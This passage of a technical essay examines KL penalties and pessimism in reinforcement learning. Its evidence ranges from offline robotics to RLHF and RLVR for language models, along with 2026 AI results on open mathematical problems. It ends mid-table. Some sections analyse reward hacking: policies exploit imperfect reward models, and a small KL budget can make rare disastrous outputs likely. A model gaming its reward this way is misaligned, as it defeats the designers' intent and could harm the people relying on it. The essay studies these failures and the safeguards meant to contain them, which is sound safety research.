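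As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary planning over the steps that the reference supports. In the earlier driving example, this kind of planning combined two people's roads into a faster route.

Some training methods instead adjust each step by a value that assumes the old policy will finish the output. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that these adjustments generally don't add up to the best policy for whole outputs. Using such a value is like judging the early attack in the StarCraft example by how well people follow it up.

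### A limit on the gain in reward

The KL divergence also limits how much the average reward can rise. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the bound

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\ \le\ \sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the spread of rewards among the reference's outputs. The bound requires sub-Gaussian rewards, meaning roughly that extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

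If the rewards are exactly normal, the best policy reaches the bound. Suppose the reference's answers score 100 on average, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 15. Then a policy can raise the average to at most 130 with 2 nats of divergence and 160 with 8 nats, whatever algorithm trains it. If all the answers are equally good, $\sigma$ is zero and no amount of divergence raises the average, so a policy can improve on the human model's answers only if they vary in quality.

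The bound can be too loose to be useful when successes are rare. If a designer knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the safe choice is $\sigma=\tfrac12$. The bound then exceeds 1, the largest possible gain, once the divergence exceeds 2 nats. In the one-in-a-million example, the bound is 1.76 at 6.2 nats, while the actual gain is 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, the bound is 0.31 and the actual gain is about 0.02.

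Using the ordinary standard deviation instead would be worse. For a reward that arrives once in a million attempts, the standard deviation is 0.001, so the limit for 6.2 nats would be about 0.0035. The true gain is more than a hundred times larger because the policy can make rare successes common, and $\sigma$ must reflect that.

For some rewards, no such bound exists. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, a policy can achieve any average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference. Suppose the reference gets a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A policy that produces outputs worth at least 1,000 points 1 percent of the time raises the average by about 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. Producing outputs worth at least a million points once in 100,000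 attempts raises the average by the same amount, but with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. This can't happen if the reward has a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer.

### When the reference is wrongly confident

All these KL divergences depend on the probabilities in the reference model, which can be wrong. If people take an action once in 100 cases but the model gives it a probability of one in a billion, a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats instead of 4.6. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports a severe version of this error in simulated robots.

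Their reference policies used neural networks to predict a normal distribution of actions in each state. If the learner's distribution has the same width $\sigma_0$ as the reference's but a different center, the divergence is

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the two centers. A difference of 0.5 costs 12.5 nats when the width is 0.1 and 1,250 nats when it is 0.01.

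The networks were trained only to fit the recorded actions, and their predicted width shrank toward zero in states far from the demonstrations, where a sensible reference would become less certain. The penalty was therefore largest where the reference had the least evidence, and it pushed the learner toward predictions that were often bad.

Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy that achieved 60 percent of the best possible performance, fixed the centers of its action distributions, and changed only their width. As the width shrank, the penalty and the size of the training updates exploded, and the learner did worse or failed altogether. Neither setting a minimum width nor averaging several networks solved the problem.

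The remedy was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, the researchers gave several reference policies the same centers, or predicted actions, which were good enough to succeed about 80 percent of the time. The learner succeeded at most 20 percent of the time with widths from neural networks, and nearly every time with widths from the Gaussian process. The demonstrators' skill can't explain the difference, because the centers were the same.

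These learners could practice in the simulator, so a weak penalty in unfamiliar states let them explore and correct their mistakes. An offline learner can't test its actions this way. If its reference policy became very uncertain in unfamiliar states, the KL penalty would do little to restrain the learner where its value estimates were least reliable.

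## Does staying near the starting model limit language models?

During reinforcement learning, a language model writes new answers and receives a score for each, so it can find out whether an unusual answer works. An offline learner can't do this, which is much of the reason for making it pessimistic. Developers still often penalize language models for departing from the starting model, but since 2025 they have disagreed about whether they should.

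### Human ratings and checked answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from the comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The training objective also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the language model moves away from the reference policy, usually the same model before this stage of training.

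The penalty serves much the same purpose here as in offline RL. The comparisons are a fixed dataset, and the reward model may badly overrate answers unlike any that people compared. Writing new answers doesn't correct these errors, because the same reward model scores the new answers too. It is as if the learner in the hospital example could prescribe the untried drug combination but had to estimate the outcome with its own additive model instead of observing the patient.

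Language models avoid one difficulty of offline RL, which is having to estimate what would have followed an action. The model writes the whole answer before receiving a score, so the score reflects how the answer actually continued.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the answer is right, so no reward model is needed. If the language model overrates an approach, the approach fails the check, and training makes it less likely. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-play more than offline learning. Developers have dropped the penalty mainly in this kind of training.

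The reference policy also differs from a single demonstrator because it has learned from the writing of a vast number of people. The earlier calculation for the strongest player in a collection of games applies here. If the reference had learned the text perfectly, a policy that always wrote like the best author would have a KL divergence from it of at most 13.8 nats, even if that author supplied only a millionth of the text. A weak KL penalty allows that much divergence.

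Combining two authors' knowledge could require moving much further from the starting model. If no single author would have written a certain argument, a perfect model of individual authors would give it almost no probability. Actual language models blend their sources, so they probably don't have to move as far to produce such combinations.

### Training with and without the penalty

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a model to reason at length without a KL penalty. They argue that the penalty is unnecessary here because a model that learns long reasoning can move far from its starting point, whereas training from human feedback is meant to keep a model close to it. Their reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

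The 32-billion-parameter model went from almost zero to 50 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for high school students. DeepSeek's earlier method had reached 47 percent from the same starting model with twice as many training steps. The researchers began with a basic version of GRPO that scored 30 percent and added their other changes one at a time, but they did not separately measure the effect of dropping the penalty. Their result shows that a model can do well without the penalty, but not whether the penalty would have held it back.

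DAPO keeps a different restraint, called clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of training. The usual limit is 20 percent, so a token's probability can rise from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent. DAPO raises the limit to 28 percent so that unlikely tokens can become likely sooner. A token's probability can then rise from 1 percent to 50 percent in about 16 rounds instead of 22. Clipping compares the policy with its previous version, so it slows the policy's change without limiting how far the policy eventually moves.

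In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that training easily collapsed without the KL penalty. They trained models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on more than 100,000 questions about videos of rooms, such as how many objects of one kind a room contains or how far apart two objects are. A coefficient $\beta$ of just 0.0001 was enough to prevent the collapse. With it, the smaller model's average score on a separate benchmark rose from 23.3 to 35.4 and the larger model's from 32.2 to 40.7.

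The evidence for the collapse is a training curve that tracks the reward for using the required answer format, and Liao and colleagues suggest that the problem may be specific to this kind of task. Such a weak penalty can hardly keep a model near its starting point. A policy that had diverged by 100 nats would be penalized by only 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the penalty probably helped by steadying the training.

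Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *APO*. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The table gives the model's scores on two tests of mathematical reasoning.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
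| GRPO with a penalty that weakens on hard questions | 66.1 | 40.1 |

The model without the penalty learned faster, but its MathVista performance later began to fall, while the penalized model kept improving slowly. The penalized model also did better on tests of general ability. Hong and colleagues think the unpenalized model lost some of what it had learned before this training as it moved away from its starting point.

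On MathVista, the advantage of removing the penalty comes almost entirely from statistical reasoning, where the model scored 78.1 without the penalty and 69.4 with it. In the other three categories that Hong and colleagues report, the two versions scored within a point of each other.

Their own method, in the last row of the table, weakens the penalty on a correct answer when the model usually gets the question wrong. If a share $d$ of the sampled answers are wrong, it multiplies the usual penalty on the correct ones by

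$$f(d)=1-e^{\,e(d-1)}$$

When one of eight answers is correct, the penalty is 29 percent of its usual size, and when half are correct, it is 74 percent. Scaling the penalty this way worked better than using the full penalty or none. This fits the theory, because a model has to move far from its starting point to make a rare solution common, but it can change little on questions it already answers well.

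Other developers vary the penalty over time. Hong and colleagues describe one project that trained general reasoning without a penalty and added one in a second stage, and another that gradually increased the penalty. In all of these designs, the penalty makes training steadier or helps the model retain old skills, but leaves it somewhat less free to learn a new one. This tradeoff does not depend on the reference model's "human" level of performance.

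### Do models learn to solve new questions?

A model can score higher on one attempt because it has learned to solve new questions, or because it more reliably solves questions it could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers let a model attempt each question many times and count the questions it solves at least once, which is its empirical support. Several studies found that RLVR models solve more questions than their starting models with one attempt per question, but fewer with many.

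Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question before and after RLVR, using benchmarks that covered mathematics, science, code, factual questions and puzzles. In the main comparisons, each model got between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only after training | Only before training | Neither |
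|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

ProRL is a method for unusually long training that includes a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference model. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained the ability to solve 48 questions but lost the ability to solve 175 others, so the share it could solve at all fell from about 75 to 72 percent. Every other model in the study also lost more questions than it gained.

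ProRL's starting model had learned to copy the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The KL penalty therefore pulled the ProRL model toward another AI system's way of reasoning at least as much as toward people's.

ProRL made the model much more reliable. On a hard graph-coloring task, which requires coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points match, the ProRL-trained model answered 96 percent of questions correctly in one attempt, while the starting model answered 12 percent. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100 percent. The starting model's rare successes are useful only to someone who can check thousands of answers, so for most practical purposes the trained model is much better at the task.

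On a leg-counting task, the trained model answered 28 percent of questions correctly with one attempt, compared with 4 percent for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model did better, at 40 percent to the trained model's 30. Training seems to have made the model more reliable on some questions and less able to answer others.

Individual entries in the table depend partly on luck. A model that solves a question once in 1,024 attempts on average has about a 37 percent chance of failing every attempt in a set of 1,024. If two identical models each made 1,024 attempts at such a question, nearly half the time one would solve it and the other wouldn't. But luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a difference as large as 48 to 175.

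Guessing is harder to rule out as an explanation, because answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a program that guessed at random would almost certainly hit the right one within 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts on the 2024 contest, the starting model solved 93.3 percent of the questions and an earlier version of ProRL solved 83.3 percent. The starting model doesn't guess at random, but its answers are more varied than ProRL's. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the entropy of the final answers was 1.30 before training and 0.66 after ProRL, which is like spreading the answers evenly over nearly four possibilities before training and about two afterward. Some of the questions that training "lost" may therefore be ones the starting model had solved by lucky guesses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking only final answers can distort the results when models get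 many attempts.

### Losing coverage without a penalty

The title of the study by Wu and colleagues suggests that something ties a trained model to its starting point. A KL penalty is the obvious candidate, but it would not by itself make the model fail questions it could answer before training. When correct answers are rewarded, the best policy under the penalty does at least as well as the starting model on every question. If anything, the penalty should help preserve the starting model's rare successes.

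Wu and colleagues also tested DAPO, which has no KL penalty. They trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on the same dataset in two ways: with DAPO, and with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies solutions it didn't write. The table shows the percentage of questions that each version solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | DAPO |
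|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

On a sixth benchmark, AIME 2024, DAPO had a net gain in coverage and supervised fine-tuning broke even. DAPO therefore had a net loss on four of the six benchmarks without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning had no net loss on any. With one attempt per problem, DAPO still scored higher on some benchmarks, such as Minerva, where it got 40.8 percent and supervised fine-tuning got 36.0 percent.

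Wu and colleagues compared complete training methods, so they can't tell which part of DAPO caused the losses. A plausible cause is that the model learns only from answers it writes itself. DAPO writes 16 answers to each question and discards the question for that round if all are right or all are wrong. A question the model solves once in 1,000 attempts passes this filter about 1.6 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the model learns from easier questions, and the habits it learns from them can carry over to the hard one.

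Suppose a model tries algebra in 99 percent of its attempts and geometry in 1 percent, and that some questions can be solved only with geometry, which always works on them. With 256 attempts, the model has about a 92 percent chance of solving each of those questions. If training on other questions cuts the share of geometry to one attempt in 100,000, that chance falls to about 0.3 percent. The model has become worse at these questions even though no rule forbids geometry. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions that include geometric ones avoids this.

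The losses can build up as training continues. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model with DAPO, the number of OlympiadBench questions it had lost rose from 22 to 61 between steps 30 and 300, while the number it had gained fell from 13 to 5. On two harder benchmarks, the model had net gains partway through training and net losses by the end.

ProRL also became less likely to produce some solutions written by other models. On AIME 2024 questions it could not solve before or after training, its perplexity on reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.76 to 14.91. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and this increase means that each token became about 41 percent less likely on average. This would make a long solution practically impossible to sample, even though its probability never falls to zero.

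A model trained without the KL penalty therefore still depends on its starting point. It learns from its own attempts, so what it already tends to write determines what it can learn, much as a behavior policy determines what data an offline learner has.

### The case that training extends ability

ProRL's developers are more optimistic. According to Wu and colleagues, they argue that starting models do better than trained ones with many attempts only in specialized fields they have already learned well, and that RLVR can substantially extend a model's reasoning in other fields. The question counts partly support this, since 39 of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained were outside mathematics. On three puzzle tasks, an earlier version of ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. In a separate comparison with 256 attempts per question, a weaker starting model with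 1 billion parameters gained 83 mathematics questions, about a tenth of those it could solve after training, but lost 104.

If the starting model already solves nearly every question on a benchmark, training can raise its score only slightly, so a small gain doesn't prove that training can't teach the model anything new. The benchmark may contain few questions of the right difficulty.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, show how RLVR could produce new abilities from old ones. They assume that a model already has several skills and must learn which to use at each step of a solution, when a program checks only the final answer. For a given skill at a given step, they define the ratio

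$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{the model uses the skill at this step})}{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{it does not})}$$

Training makes the skill more likely at that step if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. For example, suppose a model uses the right skill at the first step in 25 percent of its attempts. It answers correctly in 10 percent of those attempts and in 5 percent of the others, so $\rho=2$. The right skill is then used at the first step in 40 percent of the correct answers, and a model that learns from those answers will use it there more often.

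Now suppose the model chooses among four skills at each of ten steps. Random choices produce the right sequence about once in a million attempts. But if getting some steps right makes a correct answer more likely, the model can learn the sequence without first producing all of it by chance. Barzilai and colleagues prove that, when the right skill has a clear enough advantage at every step, the number of training rounds needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. If getting only some steps right doesn't make a correct answer more likely, the time needed can grow exponentially.

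The quality of the starting model also matters. If a model usually gets the second step wrong after a correct first step but does well enough with a crude shortcut, then $\rho$ favors the shortcut. Training will make the shortcut more common, even though the correct sequence would always succeed.

Barzilai and colleagues leave out the KL penalty because they think it limits a model's ability to adapt to new kinds of problem. How much it does so depends on the penalty's strength, and a weak penalty would still let the model always produce a sequence that the starting model produces once in a million attempts. Their theory does not cover problems whose solutions need a skill the starting model lacks, so it gives no reason to expect training on the model's own attempts to succeed on them.

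### Proofs that no person had found

Benchmark questions have known answers, so even a model that solves all of them has not shown that it can surpass the best people. Open problems in mathematics are a much harder test, which language models passed in 2026.

On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes several that computer scientists had pursued for decades. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method. Others include a way to multiply integers that beats a barrier from the 1960s and a much faster way to multiply matrices.

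In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of the P≠NP conjecture, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) reports that by early December, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months.

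Language models first learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, but no person had written these proofs of open problems. The models that found them have therefore passed the highest of the three thresholds, which is doing better than anything people do. Learning from people at the start evidently doesn't limit a model to what people can already do.

Some of the results look like large-scale stitching. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favorite technique that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found this technique, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as possible. Quanta Magazine reports that an AI counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 also drew on ideas from a distant field.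 Human mathematicians improved substantially on that result within weeks, so it was within people's reach once they had seen the idea.

Other results are harder to explain as combinations of existing work. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code." She said this on the first night, and experts could still find known ideas in the proof when they study it more closely.

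The models also reached conclusions that most experts thought were false. One of the October results shows that a quantum computer can carry out any operation efficiently if it has access to a suitable classical oracle, a device that answers a certain kind of question in a single step. Aaronson, who posed the problem with a colleague in 2007, writes that most researchers expected the opposite. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a longstanding claim about when certain algebraic structures determine the groups they come from. A model that averaged human opinion would probably have tried to prove the expected answer in both cases.

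The results did not depend on an enormous number of attempts at each problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and that the 372 results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which it very roughly estimates at 1 to 20 million tokens. If an attempt takes 20,000 tokens, that is enough for 50 to 1,000 attempts, fewer than Wu and colleagues allowed their much smaller models on most benchmarks. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so most could not have come from searching for a case that breaks a rule.

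We can't tell what the results imply about staying near the starting model without knowing how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing cost, the number of problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning on ten of them. It doesn't describe the training or compare the model with an earlier version, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI used a KL penalty, how strong it was, or whether the reference changed during training. The proofs are compatible with no penalty, a weak one, or one that pulled the model toward an improving reference.

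Mathematics is also unusually well suited to training without a penalty, because a program such as Lean can check a proof no matter how strange it looks. OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof for 42 percent of the October results. No such checker exists for medical advice or a policy proposal, so developers training models on those tasks often must rely on a learned reward model. If the reward model scores a strange answer too highly, sampling more answers will only reinforce the mistake.

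## What protection does the penalty give?

A learner can do harm because it misjudges what an action will lead to, or because its reward measures the wrong thing. Pessimism addresses the first problem directly by lowering estimates that rest on little evidence. It can also limit the harm from the second, because a policy that behaves much as people do has fewer ways to exploit a bad reward.

How much a penalty protects against a bad reward depends on the kind of penalty. Suppose a hospital rewards a learner for every patient who leaves within three days, and doctors have discharged one patient in 200 early, while the patient was still seriously ill. Sending everyone home immediately would earn a perfect score. With a million records, 5,000 of them early discharges, the uncertainty penalty would be only about 0.02, and the learner would adopt the practice for everyone. A KL penalty would still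 count a divergence of 5.3 nats per patient from the doctors' behavior, however many records the hospital had. Because this penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulates, it protects patients when the reward is wrong, even though it discouraged the use of a rare but effective drug in the earlier example.

Both penalties discourage actions that no doctor ever took, such as falsifying the discharge dates.

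### Good behavior from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline learners on simulated robots after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The table gives some results for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on a scale where expert performance is about 100. The data came from programs of varying skill.

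| Robot and data | Recorded behavior | Cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

In the first row, a learner whose rewards contained no information about the task did twice as well as the behavior in its data and better than the learner with the true reward.

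The hopper is a one-legged robot that is meant to move forward quickly without falling, and each recording ends if it falls. Before training with wrong rewards, the researchers deleted the steps in which it fell, so a fall led outside the data. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and each step discounts later rewards by 1 percent, a policy that stays within the data forever collects at least −100. ATAC lets its estimates go as low as −200, twice the worst possible total, so avoiding a fall can look better than falling whatever the recorded rewards are. In the medium-skill data, the recordings in which the hopper stayed up longest also scored highest, so a policy that merely avoids falling does well.

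Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner with a wrong reward $\tilde r$ approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\ V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi \text{ never leaving the support of the data}$$

The result is good if the data have a "positive bias", meaning that every policy that roughly solves this problem also does well under the true reward. Data from an optimal expert have this bias because a policy can stay within them only by acting as the expert did. Data in which longer recordings are better also have it, which can happen when a supervisor steps in before an accident. The theorem also requires the data to cover an optimal policy.

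The researchers gave the wrong-reward learners some help by trying up to four strengths of pessimism for each dataset and reward and keeping the one that scored best on the true task. A designer who had only the wrong reward couldn't do that. Deleting the falls doesn't explain the first row, though, because ATAC scored 88.1 with the true reward on the same edited data.

Conservative Q-learning seemed much less robust, probably because of the edited data rather than the missing reward. On medium-skill data for a two-legged walker, it scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards. With the falls removed from the data, it scored only 2.1 even with the true reward.

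### When the reward stops mattering

The half-cheetah robot can't end a recording by falling, so every recording lasts 1,000 steps. Scores in the mixed data range from about zero to nearly 100. A policy can stay within these data by running badly or by running well, so the reward determines which it learns. With the negated reward, ATAC did much worse than a clone.

On the expert half-cheetah data, the reward made almost no difference. The true reward mainly favors running forward, so the negated reward favors running backward, but the robot trained on it ran forward anyway. This is reassuring if the negated reward was a mistake, but it also means that designers who wanted the robot to run backward could not have made it do so by changing the reward.

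Li and colleagues warn that offline RL can preserve social biases in its data for the same reason, and that relabeling the data with a different reward does not easily correct them. For instance, if doctors never gave one group of patients adequate pain relief, a strongly pessimistic learner would also undertreat that group, even if it were rewarded highly for relieving pain.

More varied data make the learner respond more to its reward, whether that reward is good or bad. On the varied hopper data, the true reward raised ATAC from a recorded average of 15.0 to 101.5, the largest improvement in the table, but with the negated reward ATAC scored less than half of 101.5. The data that let a learner surpass its demonstrators by the most may therefore offer the least protection from a bad reward.

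If the data contain only safe states, the survival instinct should also keep the policy safe. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks by deleting every unsafe step and then running ATAC unchanged. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on about half the tasks, which was comparable to the best specialized method for each. On four circling tasks, it reached roughly three to six times the limit.

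### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that learns while it acts and can ask a mentor, such as a person, to choose an action for it. The agent considers many world-models, which predict observations and rewards from its actions, and uses Bayes's rule to update the probability of each. At every step, it does the following:

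1. It collects the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a share $c$.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst case among those models: $\max_\pi \min_\nu V^\pi_\nu$.
3. It samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the worst-case value by more than a random margin, the real mentor chooses the action.

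The mentor also chooses if the best worst-case value is zero.

Suppose the agent has three world-models, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. They predict rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 for a new treatment, and all predict 0.6 for the standard one. With $c=0.6$, the agent considers only the first model and picks the new treatment. With $c=0.9$, it also considers the second, so the new treatment's worst case is 0.5 and the agent prefers the standard one. If it then samples a world and a mentor that together predict a reward of 0.9, and draws the margin uniformly between 0 and 2, it asks the mentor 15 percent of the time.

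Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The theorem allows the agent to do better than the mentor, and they give an example in which it does. A mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, for an average of 0.75. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

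The second theorem is about safety. Let $E$ be any event that has not happened before. If $c$ is high enough, then with high probability the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, although the mentor might.

The proof uses a world-model that matches the true world exactly until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No experience before $E$ can count against this model without counting equally against the truth, so it never drops far down the list. While it is among the models that the agent considers, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent must then do something else or ask the mentor. If the model's initial probability is $w_E$, the chance that the agent causes $E$ first is at most

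$$\frac{1-c}{w_E}$$

With $w_E=10^{-5}$, keeping this chance below 1 percent takes $c=0.9999999$.

Designers don't have to describe the event, and the proof doesn't require the reward to reflect what they want. That makes this protection stronger than the survival instinct, which depends on the data having the right bias. However, the theorem covers only kinds of harm that neither the mentor nor the agent has caused before.

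The assumptions are also demanding. The true world and the mentor's policy must be among the candidates the agent considers, and actual rewards must always exceed some positive minimum. The agent must consider every world-model that a computer can run within chosen limits on time and memory, and a program within similar limits must be able to recognize $E$. Computing the agent's choices is intractable for realistic worlds. The performance guarantee holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

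The safety theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If $E$ is the first use of a drug that cures a disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave that first use to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter also show that as $c$ approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can recognize such actions. The agent surpasses the mentor by choosing better among the mentor's options, as the offline learner in the hospital did with treatment B.

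### Pushing too hard on an imperfect reward

With language models, the reward often comes from a model of human preferences, which is wrong in places. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy optimized for such a reward moves further from its starting point. They needed a true reward to compare against, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized policies for the proxies' scores.

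The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score generally kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$\text{best-of-}n:\ \ d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\ \ d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ formula, which they chose after looking at data up to about 6 nats, correctly predicted the results at 10 nats. According to the formulas, the gold score returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak for best-of-$n$, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

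In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, much as stopping early would, but did not make the policy better at any given distance from the start. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty protects a policy only when its strength happens to stop the policy near the peak of true performance. If the penalty is too weak, true performance declines after the peak, while too strong a penalty stops the policy before it has improved as much as it could.

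*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

The location of the peak depends partly on how many comparisons the proxy has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, the true gain is at most

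$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

for a KL budget of $K$ nats and $M$ comparisons. Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget adds nothing to the bound. If every answer is relevant to every question, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 13.3 nats. If only one in a thousand is relevant, they support 6.4. Ten times as many comparisons add at most 2.3 nats.

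Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fit this pattern well. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$, though a plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxies. The judge was again a large reward model, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

Under these assumptions, human feedback limits how far a policy can usefully move from its starting point, but that limit isn't tied to how well the judges themselves perform. The model also includes the assumption that comparing two answers reveals nothing about any others. Real reward models generalize, as the additive model did for the untried drug combination, and when they generalize correctly, they might support more movement than the bound allows.

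### Rare successes and rare disasters

The earlier calculation, in which a policy made a one-in-a-million solution common, also applies to harmful outputs. Raising an output's probability from $p$ to $q$ takes the same KL divergence whether the output is a brilliant proof or a disaster. If a disastrous output has a probability of one in a billion under the reference policy, a budget of 10 nats is enough to raise it to about 52 percent, and 1 nat is enough to raise it to about 6 percent.

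The policy will use its allowed KL divergence this way only if the reward favors the disaster, but that is the case where designers hope the penalty will help. A small KL divergence shows that the policy's behavior is mostly ordinary, but we can infer little from it about the worst thing the policy might do.

Quantilization directly limits how much more likely a rare output can become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A 1 percent quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by expected reward and samples from the top 1 percent, keeping their relative probabilities, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. For a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction $f$, the limit is $1/f$ times.

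A 1 percent quantilizer has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, from its reference policy. The table compares this quantilizer with policies that have only a KL limit, using the example of a disaster that the reference policy produces once in a billion attempts.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 percent quantilizer | 4.6 | 1 in 10 million |
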